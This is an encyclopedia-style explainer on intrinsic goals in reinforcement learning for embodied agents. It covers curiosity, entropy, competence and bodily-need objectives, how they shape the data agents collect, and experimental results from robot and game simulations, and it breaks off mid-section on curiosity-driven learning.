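# Intrinsic Goals in Embodied Agents: Exploration, Training Data and Unintended Behaviour

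## What intrinsic goals are and how an agent learns from them

An intrinsic goal is an objective that an artificial agent computes from its own experience. It may be based on how badly the agent predicted what it just saw, how fast its predictions are improving, how much of its surroundings it can control, or how full its battery is. An embodied agent is a program that senses and acts through a physical or simulated body. Engineers usually choose a task for such an agent and score its attempts, but with an intrinsic goal the score comes from the agent's own records, and there need not be a task. Researchers use intrinsic goals to make robots explore, to train models of how the world behaves, and to test theories of why animals play with objects that provide no food.

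### Learning from reward

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. One example is a robot arm on a table with a few wooden blocks. Many times a second, its controller receives an observation (joint angles, a camera image) and sends back an action, which is a set of commands to the motors. The rule that picks the action is called the policy. It is usually a neural network, and it is usually written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation, or state, s. After each action, the controller also receives a reward, which is a single number. The designer might set the reward to 1 whenever one block rests on another and 0 otherwise.

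Training pushes up the discounted return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. Reaching for a block earns no reward by itself, but it can still have a high return because stacking may follow.

At the start the network's settings are random and the arm flails. Many algorithms keep a running estimate V(s) of the return to expect from each state, and correct it after every step using the error

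δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the state that followed. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, calls this the reward prediction error. A positive δ means that the step went better than the estimate, so the algorithm raises V(s) and, in many designs, makes the action more likely next time. Over very many steps the credit spreads backwards from the stacked blocks to lifting, then to grasping and reaching. Nobody has to show the arm how to stack.

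A flailing arm may never stack anything, in which case every reward is 0 and it has nothing to learn from. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the example of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points come only after a long sequence of particular moves that random play almost never finds. Designers can add hints, such as a few points for touching a block, but Aubret and colleagues warn that writing hints takes expert knowledge and often introduces unexpected errors. Another solution is an intrinsic reward, which the arm receives for something that flailing does produce, such as a block sliding further than the arm's controller predicted.

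### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

The points for stacking are an extrinsic reward, a score supplied from outside for a task the designer has chosen. An intrinsic reward is computed from the agent's own observations, predictions, actions or internal state, with no task given. A common example is that one student does mathematics homework because it is interesting, while another does it for the grade. The students differ in why they do the homework, regardless of whether the reward arises inside or outside the body. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) adds a practical test that the computation may use only what the agent observes during its lifetime, without hidden facts about the environment. A stacking reward that reads the blocks' exact positions from a simulator fails this test.

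*Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Latyshev and Panov, 2023) describes three ways for an agent to use both intrinsic and task rewards. First, the designer can add the intrinsic reward to the task reward, which is simple but changes the task somewhat. Second, the designer can train a separate exploration policy on intrinsic reward alone and use it to gather experience for the task policy. Third, the designer can use the intrinsic signal to choose practice targets for the agent.

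Researchers disagree about which rewards count as intrinsic. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward intrinsic only if it depends on the agent's own policy. Its example is −log π(a|s), which is large for actions the agent rarely takes, so the reward for a movement shrinks as the movement becomes a habit. Under this definition, sugar in the mouth is an extrinsic reward because nature fixes its value. A fixed hunger signal would also be extrinsic, although the broader definition above counts it as intrinsic.

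In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues doubt that there is a hard border between intrinsic and extrinsic reward, because every reward signal an animal has, including the one for food, arises inside the animal. Their experiment separates what the designer wants from what the agent is rewarded for. A simulated agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes that could hold food. The designer's measure, which they call fitness, was the amount of food eaten in a lifetime. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions, each assigning points based on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes, and looked for the one that led to the most eating.

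In one version of the experiment, there was no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The winning reward function still gave its highest reward for being full. But when the agent was hungry, it received −0.01 if a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. That small difference was enough to make the agent spend the period without food opening boxes, so it already knew how to get the food when it appeared. The best function that rewarded only eating produced an agent that mostly stayed beside one box. Some other functions led to even more box-opening than the winner did, but those agents did not stop to eat. A reward for play can therefore work better than directly rewarding what the designer wants, but only if it is the right size. Singh and colleagues found that size by near-exhaustive search in a toy world, which nobody can do for a real robot.

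### Three things called a goal

"Goal" can mean the objective that the designer writes and the training algorithm increases. For the arm, this is a score of 1 when one block rests on another, or a formula for prediction error, the gap between what a model predicted and what the agent observed. The agent need not represent this objective internally.

"Goal" can also mean a target that the agent sets itself, such as "red block at the left edge of the table". *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines such a goal as a compact description of the target paired with a function that measures progress towards it. In the simplest case, which Gershman uses, the function gives 1 when the agent is in the target state and 0 elsewhere. Colas and colleagues propose the term "autotelic" for agents that invent and pursue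 their own targets. An agent that only collects reward for surprise has no goals in this sense, since it never represents a target. An agent that does set targets needs a sensible rule for choosing them. Gershman observes that if it chose them only to collect the reward for reaching them, it would keep picking the nearest easy one.

Finally, "goal" can mean what the trained policy actually pursues, which can differ from everything above. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of one shape and colour in small mazes, then trained most of them to find a different object. They tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 pairings, many of which included shapes or colours absent from training. They scored each object for each agent, and in about 90% of the pairings held back for testing,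 the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour, although the reward had never distinguished between them. Preferences from the first round of training also survived the second, even for features that the second target lacked.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the risk arises when a proxy goal and the intended goal lead to similar behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. For example, if the block to be lifted was always the red one in training, a robot arm may have learned to lift red things. Brown and Young used extrinsic rewards and simple mazes, so their figures do not carry over to robots with intrinsic goals. The same ambiguity still affects these robots, because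 a finite amount of training always fits more than one goal.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues propose a hierarchy that helps with the first two meanings. The top level is one permanent objective, for example to keep exploring. The next level is drives, which are temporary needs such as thirst. The lowest level is goals, which are plans with an end state, such as reaching one of two nearby wells. Once the animal has drunk, the goal and the drive are gone but the objective remains. They insist on a single objective to stop an infinite regress, in which each goal needs a higher goal to explain it.

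The hierarchy of goals is a theoretical proposal when applied to animals. It ends the regress of goals serving higher goals by assuming a top objective, but what that objective is remains in dispute. A robot does have a top objective, because a person specified it. The hierarchy has no place for a goal that a policy picks up by accident during training.

### What a body adds

*Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) uses "embodiment" for the whole arrangement of sensors, shape, moving parts, motors and low-level control through which an agent interacts with the world. This arrangement limits what the agent can do, whatever its reward. Moreno-Bote and colleagues compare two simulated four-legged robots with the same body. One is rewarded for speed to the right and ends up only running right. The other is rewarded for keeping its future actions and states varied (their "maximum occupancy principle").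 It walks, turns, spins and jumps, but does not fly because it has four legs and no wings.

Designers often narrow the choices further. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, trained a simulated fruit fly with an intrinsic reward as its only learning signal. Ten times a second, its policy picks one of seven behaviours: forward, left, hard left, right, hard right, stop or groom. Fixed controllers then compute the leg movements. The fly receives only compound-eye images, a smell signal from each side, and a sense of its own joints and motion, so it has to move to find out anything else about the arena.

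Moving carries risks for a robot. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a robot built for reinforcement learning research, reports that the robot gradually wore holes in its feet while learning. Its designers had expected rough treatment and had given it large motors for its size and joints that keep its parts from hitting each other. Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe a worse outcome than wear, which they call terminal states. After one of these, such as a flat battery or a crippling fall, the agent can do little or nothing more. Training in a simulator removes the physical danger, but *The Open Ant* notes that policies can exploit a simulator's errors and learn movements that fail on the real machine.

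The largest difference here is in the data. The builders of language models started with a huge stock of text that people had written for other reasons. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that robot experience does not exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator. The policy then determines what that experience contains. Latyshev and Panov describe a loop in which the agent acts, stores what happened, and trains on the stored data to improve both its policy and its world model, which learns to predict what the agent will observe after an action. If an arm never touches the blue block, its data will contain no examples of how the block behaves when pushed, and further training on the same data cannot supply them.

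### Origins and main kinds

Animals explore and manipulate objects even without an outside reward. This did not fit Clark Hull's theory, influential in psychology in the mid-twentieth century, which traced all behaviour to bodily needs such as hunger, or to signals that animals had learned to associate with those needs. As Singh and colleagues recount, Harry Harlow argued in 1950 that monkeys must have a separate drive to manipulate things, since they would work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any outside reward. Hungry rats sometimes explored instead of eating, and rats would cross electrified grids to reach new places. From the 1950s Daniel Berlyne studied what arouses curiosity and, according to *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity*, identified novelty, complexity, uncertainty and conflict.

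Researchers began applying these ideas to machines around 1990. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, defined curiosity as the desire to improve a world model. An earlier version had rewarded a controller whenever the model's predictions were wrong. Once the model had learned a situation, the reward stopped, and the controller became "bored" and went elsewhere. Schmidhuber also saw that the controller would stay wherever events were inherently unpredictable, because the model would keep making errors there. Later, Andrew Barto, Satinder Singh and others worked out how such rewards fit into ordinary reinforcement learning. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan connected the idea back to psychology. They defined an activity as intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, whatever those pieces mean. Aubret and colleagues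 adopt this definition, which is close in spirit to Berlyne's list.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 intrinsic objectives and sorts them into curiosity, entropy and competence. Bodily needs are a fourth kind, with a separate history going back to Hull.

- Curiosity objectives reward errors, uncertainty or improvement in the agent's predictions.
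- Entropy objectives reward visits to situations that are rare in the agent's experience so far.
- Competence objectives reward the agent for having distinct effects that it can produce reliably.
- Bodily-need objectives reward the agent for keeping internal variables, such as energy or temperature, near their target values.

The families overlap, and Keller and colleagues offer theirs only as a way of organising the field.

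### Entropy and mutual information

Two quantities from information theory turn up in many of the formulas, and a coin is enough to explain both. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

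I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Give the robot arm a coin and two commands, "heads" and "tails", which it issues equally often. If it carefully sets the coin down as commanded, the visible face has an entropy of 1 bit, the command removes all of it, and the mutual information between command and face is 1 bit. If the gripper fumbles one time in ten and shows the wrong face, the figure drops to about 0.53 bits. If the arm tosses the coin whatever the command, the face still has 1 bit of entropy, but the mutual information is 0.

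Even with one coin, the choice of formula affects which action is rewarded more. A reward for varied observations is the same for placing the coin and tossing it, while a reward for control is higher for placing it. A reward for raw prediction error is higher for tossing, and because no model can learn to predict a fair toss, the reward continues for as long as the arm keeps tossing. Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe larger examples of the same problem. An agent that seeks information but cannot recognise noise sits in front of a television showing static, one that seeks variety never leaves an enormous roulette table, and one that seeks only to keep its body in a steady state shuts itself in a dark room with food and water. They acknowledge that these are caricatures. Real agents have imperfect training and bodies that get in the way, so experiments are needed to find out whether they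 do anything similar when training optimises such an objective hard.

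## How an intrinsic goal decides what the agent learns from

An intrinsic goal affects what an agent learns by shaping the policy that collects its experience. As the world model learns from that experience, the same events produce different rewards, and the policy changes again. Two similar reward formulas can therefore lead to very different datasets.

### The loop step by step

Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, describe a system built at DeepMind that goes round this loop with prediction error as its only reward:

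1. The policy controls a simulated robot, and the system stores each transition: the state s, the action a and the next state s′.
2. The world model f predicts the next state for a batch of stored transitions, and the size of its error sets the reward, r⁽ʲ⁾ = tanh(η · (f⁽ʲ⁾(s, a) − s′)²). Here j counts the updates the model has had so far, η is a fixed scale, and the tanh function keeps the reward below 1.
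3. The model trains on the same batch, which turns f⁽ʲ⁾ into f⁽ʲ⁺¹⁾ and usually lowers its error on those transitions.
4. The policy trains on the rewarded batch, so it takes highly rewarded actions more often. It then goes back to controlling the robot.

Unlike a fixed reward for stacking blocks, the reward in step 2 changes with every update of the model, so no policy stays the best for long. A push that earned a high reward a thousand updates ago may now earn almost nothing.

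The results also depend on which experience the system keeps. Groth and colleagues used one store for the model and another for the policy, each holding 50,000 short trajectories. When the model's store is full, new trajectories replace randomly chosen ones, so some early experience remains. The policy's store drops the oldest trajectories first because their rewards are the most out of date. The system does not recompute these rewards, so the policy trains on values from roughly the last 780 versions of the model.

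DreamerV3, a widely used model-based agent, trains its policy on sequences imagined by its world model, which are 15 steps long in the experiments of Keller and colleagues. The world model predicts the result of each action, and the agent computes the intrinsic reward from that prediction. The policy can therefore learn to seek out a promising place before the agent has been there. However, only real steps add new data, so the imagined training is no better than the real experience used to train the world model.

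### A hundred pushes under two goals

One of the simplest intrinsic rewards needs no world model. The agent keeps a tally N(s) of its visits to each situation and receives a count bonus:

r = 1/√N(s)

The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.2 on the 25th.

Suppose a robot arm has a red block, a blue block, a green block and a die in front of it. At each step it pushes the object that currently offers the largest reward and records what happens. With the count bonus, a second push of the red block earns 0.71, while a first push of any other object earns 1, so the arm moves on. After 100 steps it has pushed each object 25 times and collected a total reward of about 34.6. Pushing a single object 100 times would have earned about 18.6.

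An identical arm receives a reward equal to its model's prediction error. We assume the error is 1/n on the nth push of each block and always 0.3 on the die, because practice does not help the model predict a roll. The arm pushes each block three times, for rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.33. A fourth push would earn only 0.25, so the arm rolls the die for the remaining 91 steps.

| | Count bonus | Prediction error |
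|---|---|---|
| Pushes of the red block | 25 | 3 |
| Pushes of the blue block | 25 | 3 |
| Pushes of the green block | 25 | 3 |
| Rolls of the die | 25 | 91 |
| Model's error on the next push of a block | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Both datasets have 100 rows, and the same learning algorithm can train on either, but the model trained on the count-bonus data predicts the blocks more than six times as accurately. The count bonus also wastes effort by sending the arm back to the die 25 times, because it counts visits without measuring whether there is anything left to learn.

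A plain tally also fails outside very simple environments. A robot's camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, so almost every situation would count as new and the bonus would rarely fall. Groth and colleagues mention later versions that replace the tally with an estimate of how densely the agent has visited each region.

### Behaviours that come and go

The arm in this example has the same four options throughout. In a richer setting, learning one thing makes others possible, and the kind of data the agent collects changes during training. *Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) put a simulated agent in a room 10 metres square with one or two objects drawn from 16 shapes. The agent could move, turn, and apply a force and a twist to any object within 2 metres. Its world model was trained to infer an action from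 images taken before and after it. A second network, the self-model, estimated the size of the world model's future errors after each possible action. The agent favoured actions with large estimated errors.

At first the agent mostly moved about and rarely touched anything. The world model learned the effects of the agent's own movement, and its error fell. Then the error rose because the agent had begun to seek out objects, whose motion is harder to predict. With two objects in the room and a self-model that predicted 40 steps ahead, the agent entered a third stage, where it brought the objects together and interacted with both. This stage did not appear when the self-model predicted only 5 steps ahead. Nobody programmed the sequence, which followed the order in which parts of the room became predictable.

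By the end, the curious agent was interacting with an object in 61.1% of frames, compared with 0.4% for a random agent. Haber and colleagues tested two identical world models, one trained on each agent's data, on a set of object interactions. The model trained on the curious agent's data identified the applied force correctly 51.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the other model. When they reused the models' image features to tell the 16 shapes apart, accuracy was 28.5% with the curious agent's data and 12.3% with the random agent's. The two models performed almost equally on the agent's own movement, which both datasets covered well.

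These gains came from data alone, but about 150 times as much contact with objects raised accuracy on force by only nine percentage points. Another comparison suggests that the network's ability to use the data limited the gain. Haber and colleagues froze the image-processing part of the network at random settings and let the agent explore as before. It still interacted with an object in 47.9% of frames, but its accuracy on force was just 33.1%, below that of the random agent with a fully trainable network.

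Groth and colleagues followed two more complicated bodies for 100,000 episodes each. One was a JACO robot arm with a three-fingered hand and two cubes in a bin with sloping walls. The other was the OP3, a small humanoid with 20 joints. Each timeline below comes from a single run.

| Episodes | Robot arm | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15,000 | Pushes both cubes about, then up the sloping walls | Learns to stay upright within about 2,000 episodes, then stumbles forwards and backwards |
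| 15,000 to 30,000 | Handles mainly the red cube and lifts it, by 25,000 without help from the slopes | Begins to swing its arms and take bigger steps |
| Around 40,000 | Carries cubes out of the workspace | Balances on one leg, catches itself when falling backwards, sits down |
| 55,000 onwards | Balances cubes on their edges and corners, then tries moving both at once | Walks with quick turns and backward leaps, then returns to balancing with variations |

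The designers' rules contributed to some of this. The simulator ended an episode when the humanoid leaned more than 15 degrees from upright, and the reward was never negative. Falling cut off further reward, so staying upright was worth learning even though the reward formula has no term for balance.

Most of these behaviours did not last, because a single network held the whole policy. Once the model could predict how a lifted cube would move, lifting earned less reward, and training the policy to seek the next source of prediction error overwrote the weights that had produced lifting. Groth and colleagues saved the policy every 100 episodes to see whether the lost behaviours had any use. They then trained a new policy to lift the red cube, and let it draw on five randomly chosen saved policies while it explored. Averaged over five runs, saved policies from episodes 10,000 to 30,000 helped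 about as much as a hand-designed curriculum with extra rewards for reaching and moving the cube.

The choice of task helped, because the curious arm was already lifting cubes steadily from about episode 20,000 to 35,000, so the late policies could already do much of what the task required. A run of 100,000 episodes also leaves 1,000 saved policies, and Groth and colleagues had no automatic way to find the useful ones. Their result still shows that the last policy from a curious run can be a poor record of what the run discovered. The stored data may be a better record if another learner can use them.

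### Training other learners on the same data

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, tested this with a procedure called ExORL. An explorer first acts for a million steps in a simulated body, with no task. The experimenters then choose a task and work out what reward each stored transition would have earned. A separate learner trains on the labelled data and does not act in the environment until it is tested. The study used five learners and nine explorers, eight with intrinsic goals and one that acted at random.

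Yarats and colleagues compared two datasets collected with a two-legged walker, one by an explorer that sought out rarely visited states and the other by an agent learning to stand. They trained TD3, a standard learning algorithm, on each dataset for standing, walking, running and flipping. Scores were 106% higher on average with the exploratory data. The other agent had practised only standing, and data collected for one task transferred badly to the rest. With a mixture of one quarter exploratory data and three quarters task data, TD3 did nearly as well on new tasks as with exploratory data alone.

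More exploration sometimes produced less useful data. For reaching a target with the JACO arm, data from random actions worked better than data from any of the eight intrinsic goals. The intrinsic goals had driven the arm out of the workspace, to positions with little reward, while random actions kept the hand near its starting point. The best exploration method also depended on the amount of data. On the walker, a skill-discovery goal did best with small datasets and a prediction-error goal with large ones.

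Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test at about the same time, with a single learner and 14 tasks. Averaged over the tasks, data from random actions worked nearly as well as data from curious explorers, but the results varied widely between tasks. In catching a ball in a cup, the learner scored 943 out of 1,000 with random data and 978 with the best exploratory data. In a harder version, with a more restricted starting position and rarer rewards, it scored 0 with random data and 965 with the best exploratory data. In making the walker stand, it scored 627 with the best exploratory data and 993 with data from an agent trained to stand.

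The cup results are the clearest evidence here that data matters. With the same learner and the same number of transitions, performance ranged from complete failure to near-perfect depending on the explorer. Other experiments show that the learner can matter just as much. Yarats and colleagues found that a version of TD3 that stays close to the actions in its dataset did best on task data but struggled on exploratory data, where plain TD3 did better. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that TD3 with an added pretraining stage did better on a tenth of each exploratory dataset than plain TD3 did on the whole dataset.

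Changing the learner may even reverse which explorer's data is better. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, compared datasets from several explorers in small grid worlds made of rooms. Two explorers, a skill-discovery method called CIC and their own method ROVER, covered much the same places, but CIC spread its visits fairly evenly while ROVER returned more often to the starting area and the corridors. In every run, a cautious learner that avoids actions with little data reached the farthest goal in 26 steps using the ROVER data and failed to reach it using the CIC data. A less cautious learner did better on average with the CIC data, but its results varied so much over seven runs that the reversal is only suggestive.

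*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compares learners on 114 fixed datasets and finds that careful tuning changes their ranking. Some differences that earlier studies attributed to data or algorithms may therefore come from untuned settings.

In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of agents that differed in almost nothing except which one had collected the data. They trained a DreamerV3 agent on each of 31 tasks and recorded every batch of data it trained on. A second agent, with the same design but different random starting settings, then trained on the same batches in the same order. The second agent usually did worse. In a simple maze, only the first agent reached the goal.

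Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the feedback loop between an agent's policy and the data it collects. Suppose an agent's model wrongly predicts a high reward behind a wall. The policy goes there and finds no reward, and the new data correct the model. The second agent's model makes different mistakes, and nothing led the first agent to collect the data that would correct them. The maze results fit this account. The first agent's final route ran through places that appeared a median of 650 times in the data, while the second agent wandered through places that appeared a median of 37 times.

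Exploratory data offset much of this disadvantage because they covered more of the places where a new agent might go wrong. Data from skilled performance alone made it worse. But on hard tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run, purely exploratory data contained too much irrelevant material, and a reward that combined the task with exploration gave better results. Chen and colleagues also let the learner collect its own data whenever its model's errors became unusually large, and it recovered most of the lost performance with extra data equal to about 6% of the original dataset.

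These results don't give a single figure for how much of an agent's performance the data explain. Lambert and colleagues say they could not fully separate the limits of their learner from the quality of its data. The data limit how well a learner can do, and how close it comes to that limit depends on its algorithm, tuning and random starting settings. All these experiments took place in simulators or simple games. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) warns that highly exploratory data collection could be expensive, slow or dangerous in a real setting, which would leave real robots with smaller and more uniform datasets.

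### Twenty-four goals in one agent

Keller and colleagues compared 24 goals (nine for curiosity, four for entropy and eleven for competence), far more than the earlier studies, and kept the loop running throughout. They put all the goals into one DreamerV3 framework, where a separate module for each goal reads the world model's internal state and computes the reward. The framework stops the module's gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust a network, before they reach the world model. It also keeps task rewards from shaping the world model during exploration. Each goal can therefore affect the world model only through the data that its policy collects.

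They used four sets of tests:

- In 25 control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the agent explored for a million steps using readings from its own joints and body.
- In Craftax Classic, a game about gathering resources and making tools, it explored for 5 million steps using images.
- A two-legged walker explored an environment meant for standing, and Keller and colleagues then tested it on standing, walking and running. They ran this once with joint readings and once with camera images.
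- A robot arm explored a simulated kitchen for a million steps before tests with a kettle, a light switch and a sliding cabinet.

Most of the tests were "zero-shot", which here means that the agent had no practice aimed at the task in the actual environment. A separate task policy was trained entirely on experience simulated by the world model, then tested in the actual environment. The policy had some information about the task, because the system had recorded the task rewards that the explorer happened to earn and trained a reward predictor on them.

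On the control tasks, many of the objectives matched an agent trained directly on the task, but in Craftax the best objective reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score. Many entropy and competence objectives that had beaten random exploration on the control tasks did no better than random exploration in Craftax. A plain prediction-error reward did especially well in Craftax, while the best objectives on the control tasks included two more elaborate measures of the model's uncertainty.

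Curiosity was the strongest family overall. Keller and colleagues ranked all the objectives from 0 to 100 in each of six settings and averaged the best four from each family. Curiosity scored 83, entropy 65 and competence 53. The comparison is a little unfair to entropy, because its average included all four of its objectives, even the weakest, while curiosity's used the best four of nine. They also picked the best four after seeing the results, and they present the figures as a description of this experiment. In a separate set of tests with task practice, an entropy objective called Proto-RL had an average gain of 25.8%, slightly more than the 23.8% for Never Give Up, a curiosity objective that did very well in Craftax.

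Those further tests measured how quickly an agent could learn a task after exploring. Keller and colleagues kept the world model and the stored data but trained a new task policy. After 500,000 steps of practice in Craftax, the agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8.

That saving leaves out the 5 million steps of exploration. For one task, exploring and then practising took 5.5 million steps, more than the 3.1 million. If other tasks showed the same saving, the total saved would exceed the steps spent exploring once two tasks had used the same world model. Exploration could be worthwhile sooner if practising the task took much more effort than exploring freely, as it might when a person has to supervise the practice.

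The kitchen results varied by task. In three tasks beyond the main tests, an agent with a curiosity objective opened the microwave every time, only Proto-RL had any success with the bottom burner, at 20%, and no objective led to success with the hinged cabinet. Keller and colleagues used different software versions for different groups of objectives here, and they advise against reading the results as a precise ranking.

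### Why the ranking changes

Keller and colleagues suggest several reasons why an objective can do well in one environment and badly in another. In the control tasks, the same physics governs every movement, so almost any varied movement teaches the model something about how the body behaves. Progress in Craftax depends on doing things in order. A player must gather materials and make simpler tools before making a stone pickaxe, so an explorer that visits many places may never record the sequences needed to progress.

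Never Give Up has a kind of memory that may help with such sequences. Its reward multiplies two measures of novelty, how much a state differs from recent ones and how unfamiliar it is over the agent's whole life. A state that is familiar on both counts yields little reward, which discourages the agent from circling among the same few places.

How well an objective works also depends on the form of the observations. Competence objectives estimate the mutual information between what the agent does and what follows, and Keller and colleagues suspect that these estimates become unreliable with images. When the walker agent used a camera, competence objectives fell well behind, while curiosity and entropy objectives continued to do well. The best camera-based walkers came close to a task-trained agent, so images alone do not explain the low scores in Craftax.

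The design of the world model also changed how the objectives ranked. Keller and colleagues tried three versions. The first reconstructs the current image, the second predicts a compressed code for the next observation, and the third matches a code for the current observation. In Craftax, curiosity and entropy objectives worked best with reconstruction, while competence objectives worked better without it. The same data can evidently be more useful to one kind of model than to another, much as in the experiments with fixed datasets.

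These explanations are plausible, but comparing the environments cannot confirm or rule them out. Craftax differed from the control tasks in its rules, images and use of discrete actions, and the agent in Craftax also had a much larger network and five times as many exploration steps. A cleaner test would change one of these factors at a time.

### When more imagination hurts

The task policy learns from the world model's imagined sequences, but more of this training does not always help. Keller and colleagues tried 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 updates in imagination and averaged the results over seven of the best objectives. For the camera-based walker, more updates improved the score both before and after real practice. In Craftax, more updates improved the score before practice only up to 50,000. The score after practice got worse with more updates, and at 500,000 it was much worse.

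Keller and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the model. The exploration data cover common events well, so the model may accurately predict what happens when the player gathers wood, but poorly predict the later steps of making an advanced tool. A policy that trains for a long time inside this model becomes very good at the events the model predicts well, and increasingly favours them. When real practice begins, it tends to repeat familiar actions, so it collects more examples of events the model already predicts and few of the transitions that would fill the gaps.

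Chen and colleagues describe a related danger, in which a policy that collects no new data learns to exploit its model's errors without detecting them. The evidence from Craftax is weaker at its most extreme point, 500,000 updates. The task policies with that many updates came directly from the exploration phase, while the others started from scratch on a finished world model, so they differed in more than the amount of training.

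## Rewarding surprise

An agent seeks out surprises when its reward is the prediction error of its own world model. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, computed the reward as

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ(s′) is a list of numbers, called features, that summarises the new observation, φ̂(s′) is the world model's prediction of that list, and η sets the scale of the reward. The squared gap is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. If the model predicted (2, 0, 1) and the features were (1, 0, 3), the squared differences are 1, 0 and 4, and with η = 1 the reward is half their sum, 2.5.

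The formula has no term for a task, so the agent's behaviour depends on what the features include and which parts of its surroundings are hard to predict.

### Choosing what to predict

The most direct approach is to predict every pixel of the next camera image rather than a summary of it. Pathak and colleagues describe an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so the prediction error stays high and the agent keeps watching, even though the leaves don't affect it.

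Measuring prediction error in pixels also gives small, widespread changes too much weight. Suppose an image has 1,764 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Misjudging a 10-pixel object by 0.5 per pixel adds 2.5 to the squared error. Failing to predict a barely visible flicker of 0.05 in the other 1,754 pixels adds 4.4.

Pathak and colleagues wanted features that would capture what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as another vehicle, but leave out things like the leaves. They trained a network, called an inverse dynamics model, to infer the agent's action from the features before and after each step. The movement of leaves does not help to identify the action, so training does not encourage the network to record it. The world model then predicts these features instead of pixels. However, the features could also leave out the other vehicle, because training only encourages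 the network to record what the agent's actions change.

One test used a first-person game where the agent earned a point for finding a vest about 270 steps away. When white noise replaced 40% of the image, an agent with inverse-dynamics features still achieved a perfect score. An agent that predicted pixels had solved the task without the noise, but did much worse with it.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tried an even simpler method. They passed each image through a network with random weights that were never trained, so the features stay the same throughout training. Inverse-dynamics features shift as their network learns, so a prediction that used to be right can become wrong and earn a reward when nothing new has happened. Random features may lose important details, but they seem to keep enough of a simple image, such as an Atari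 screen, to be useful.

Pixels worked badly in every environment that Burda and colleagues used for this comparison. Inverse-dynamics features had a small advantage over random features, leading to higher scores in 55% of the Atari games. The difference was clearer when the researchers moved agents trained on one level of *Super Mario Bros.* to another. Both kinds of features helped on a new level with similar colours, but only inverse-dynamics features helped when the scene changed from day to night.

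### Fifty-four environments

Burda and colleagues tested agents in 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong*, a juggling task, a four-legged robot and two versions of a maze. In the games and robot tasks, prediction error was the only reward. The researchers recorded the game scores but did not train the agents on them.

They also withheld the signal that normally marks the end of an episode, because it can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, an agent rewarded only with one point for each step it stays alive can still get a high score. Without the signal, losing the last life was an ordinary step that led back to the opening screen.

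The curious agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games with inverse-dynamics features and in 70% with random features. Random play is a weak baseline, and in some games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent scored below it. The *Mario* result was more impressive. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues' agent had crossed a little over 30% of the first level before failing at a pit that required 15 to 20 precise key presses. Burda and colleagues trained their agent for much longer, running 2,048 copies of the game at once, and it reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

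A new part of a *Mario* level is full of details the model cannot predict, so moving forward earns reward. Burda and colleagues suggest that surprise tracks progress in such games because their designers arrange new things to lead players onwards. A similar link may help explain why plain prediction error did so well in Craftax, where progress brings new materials and tools.

Several other behaviours had nothing to do with the score:

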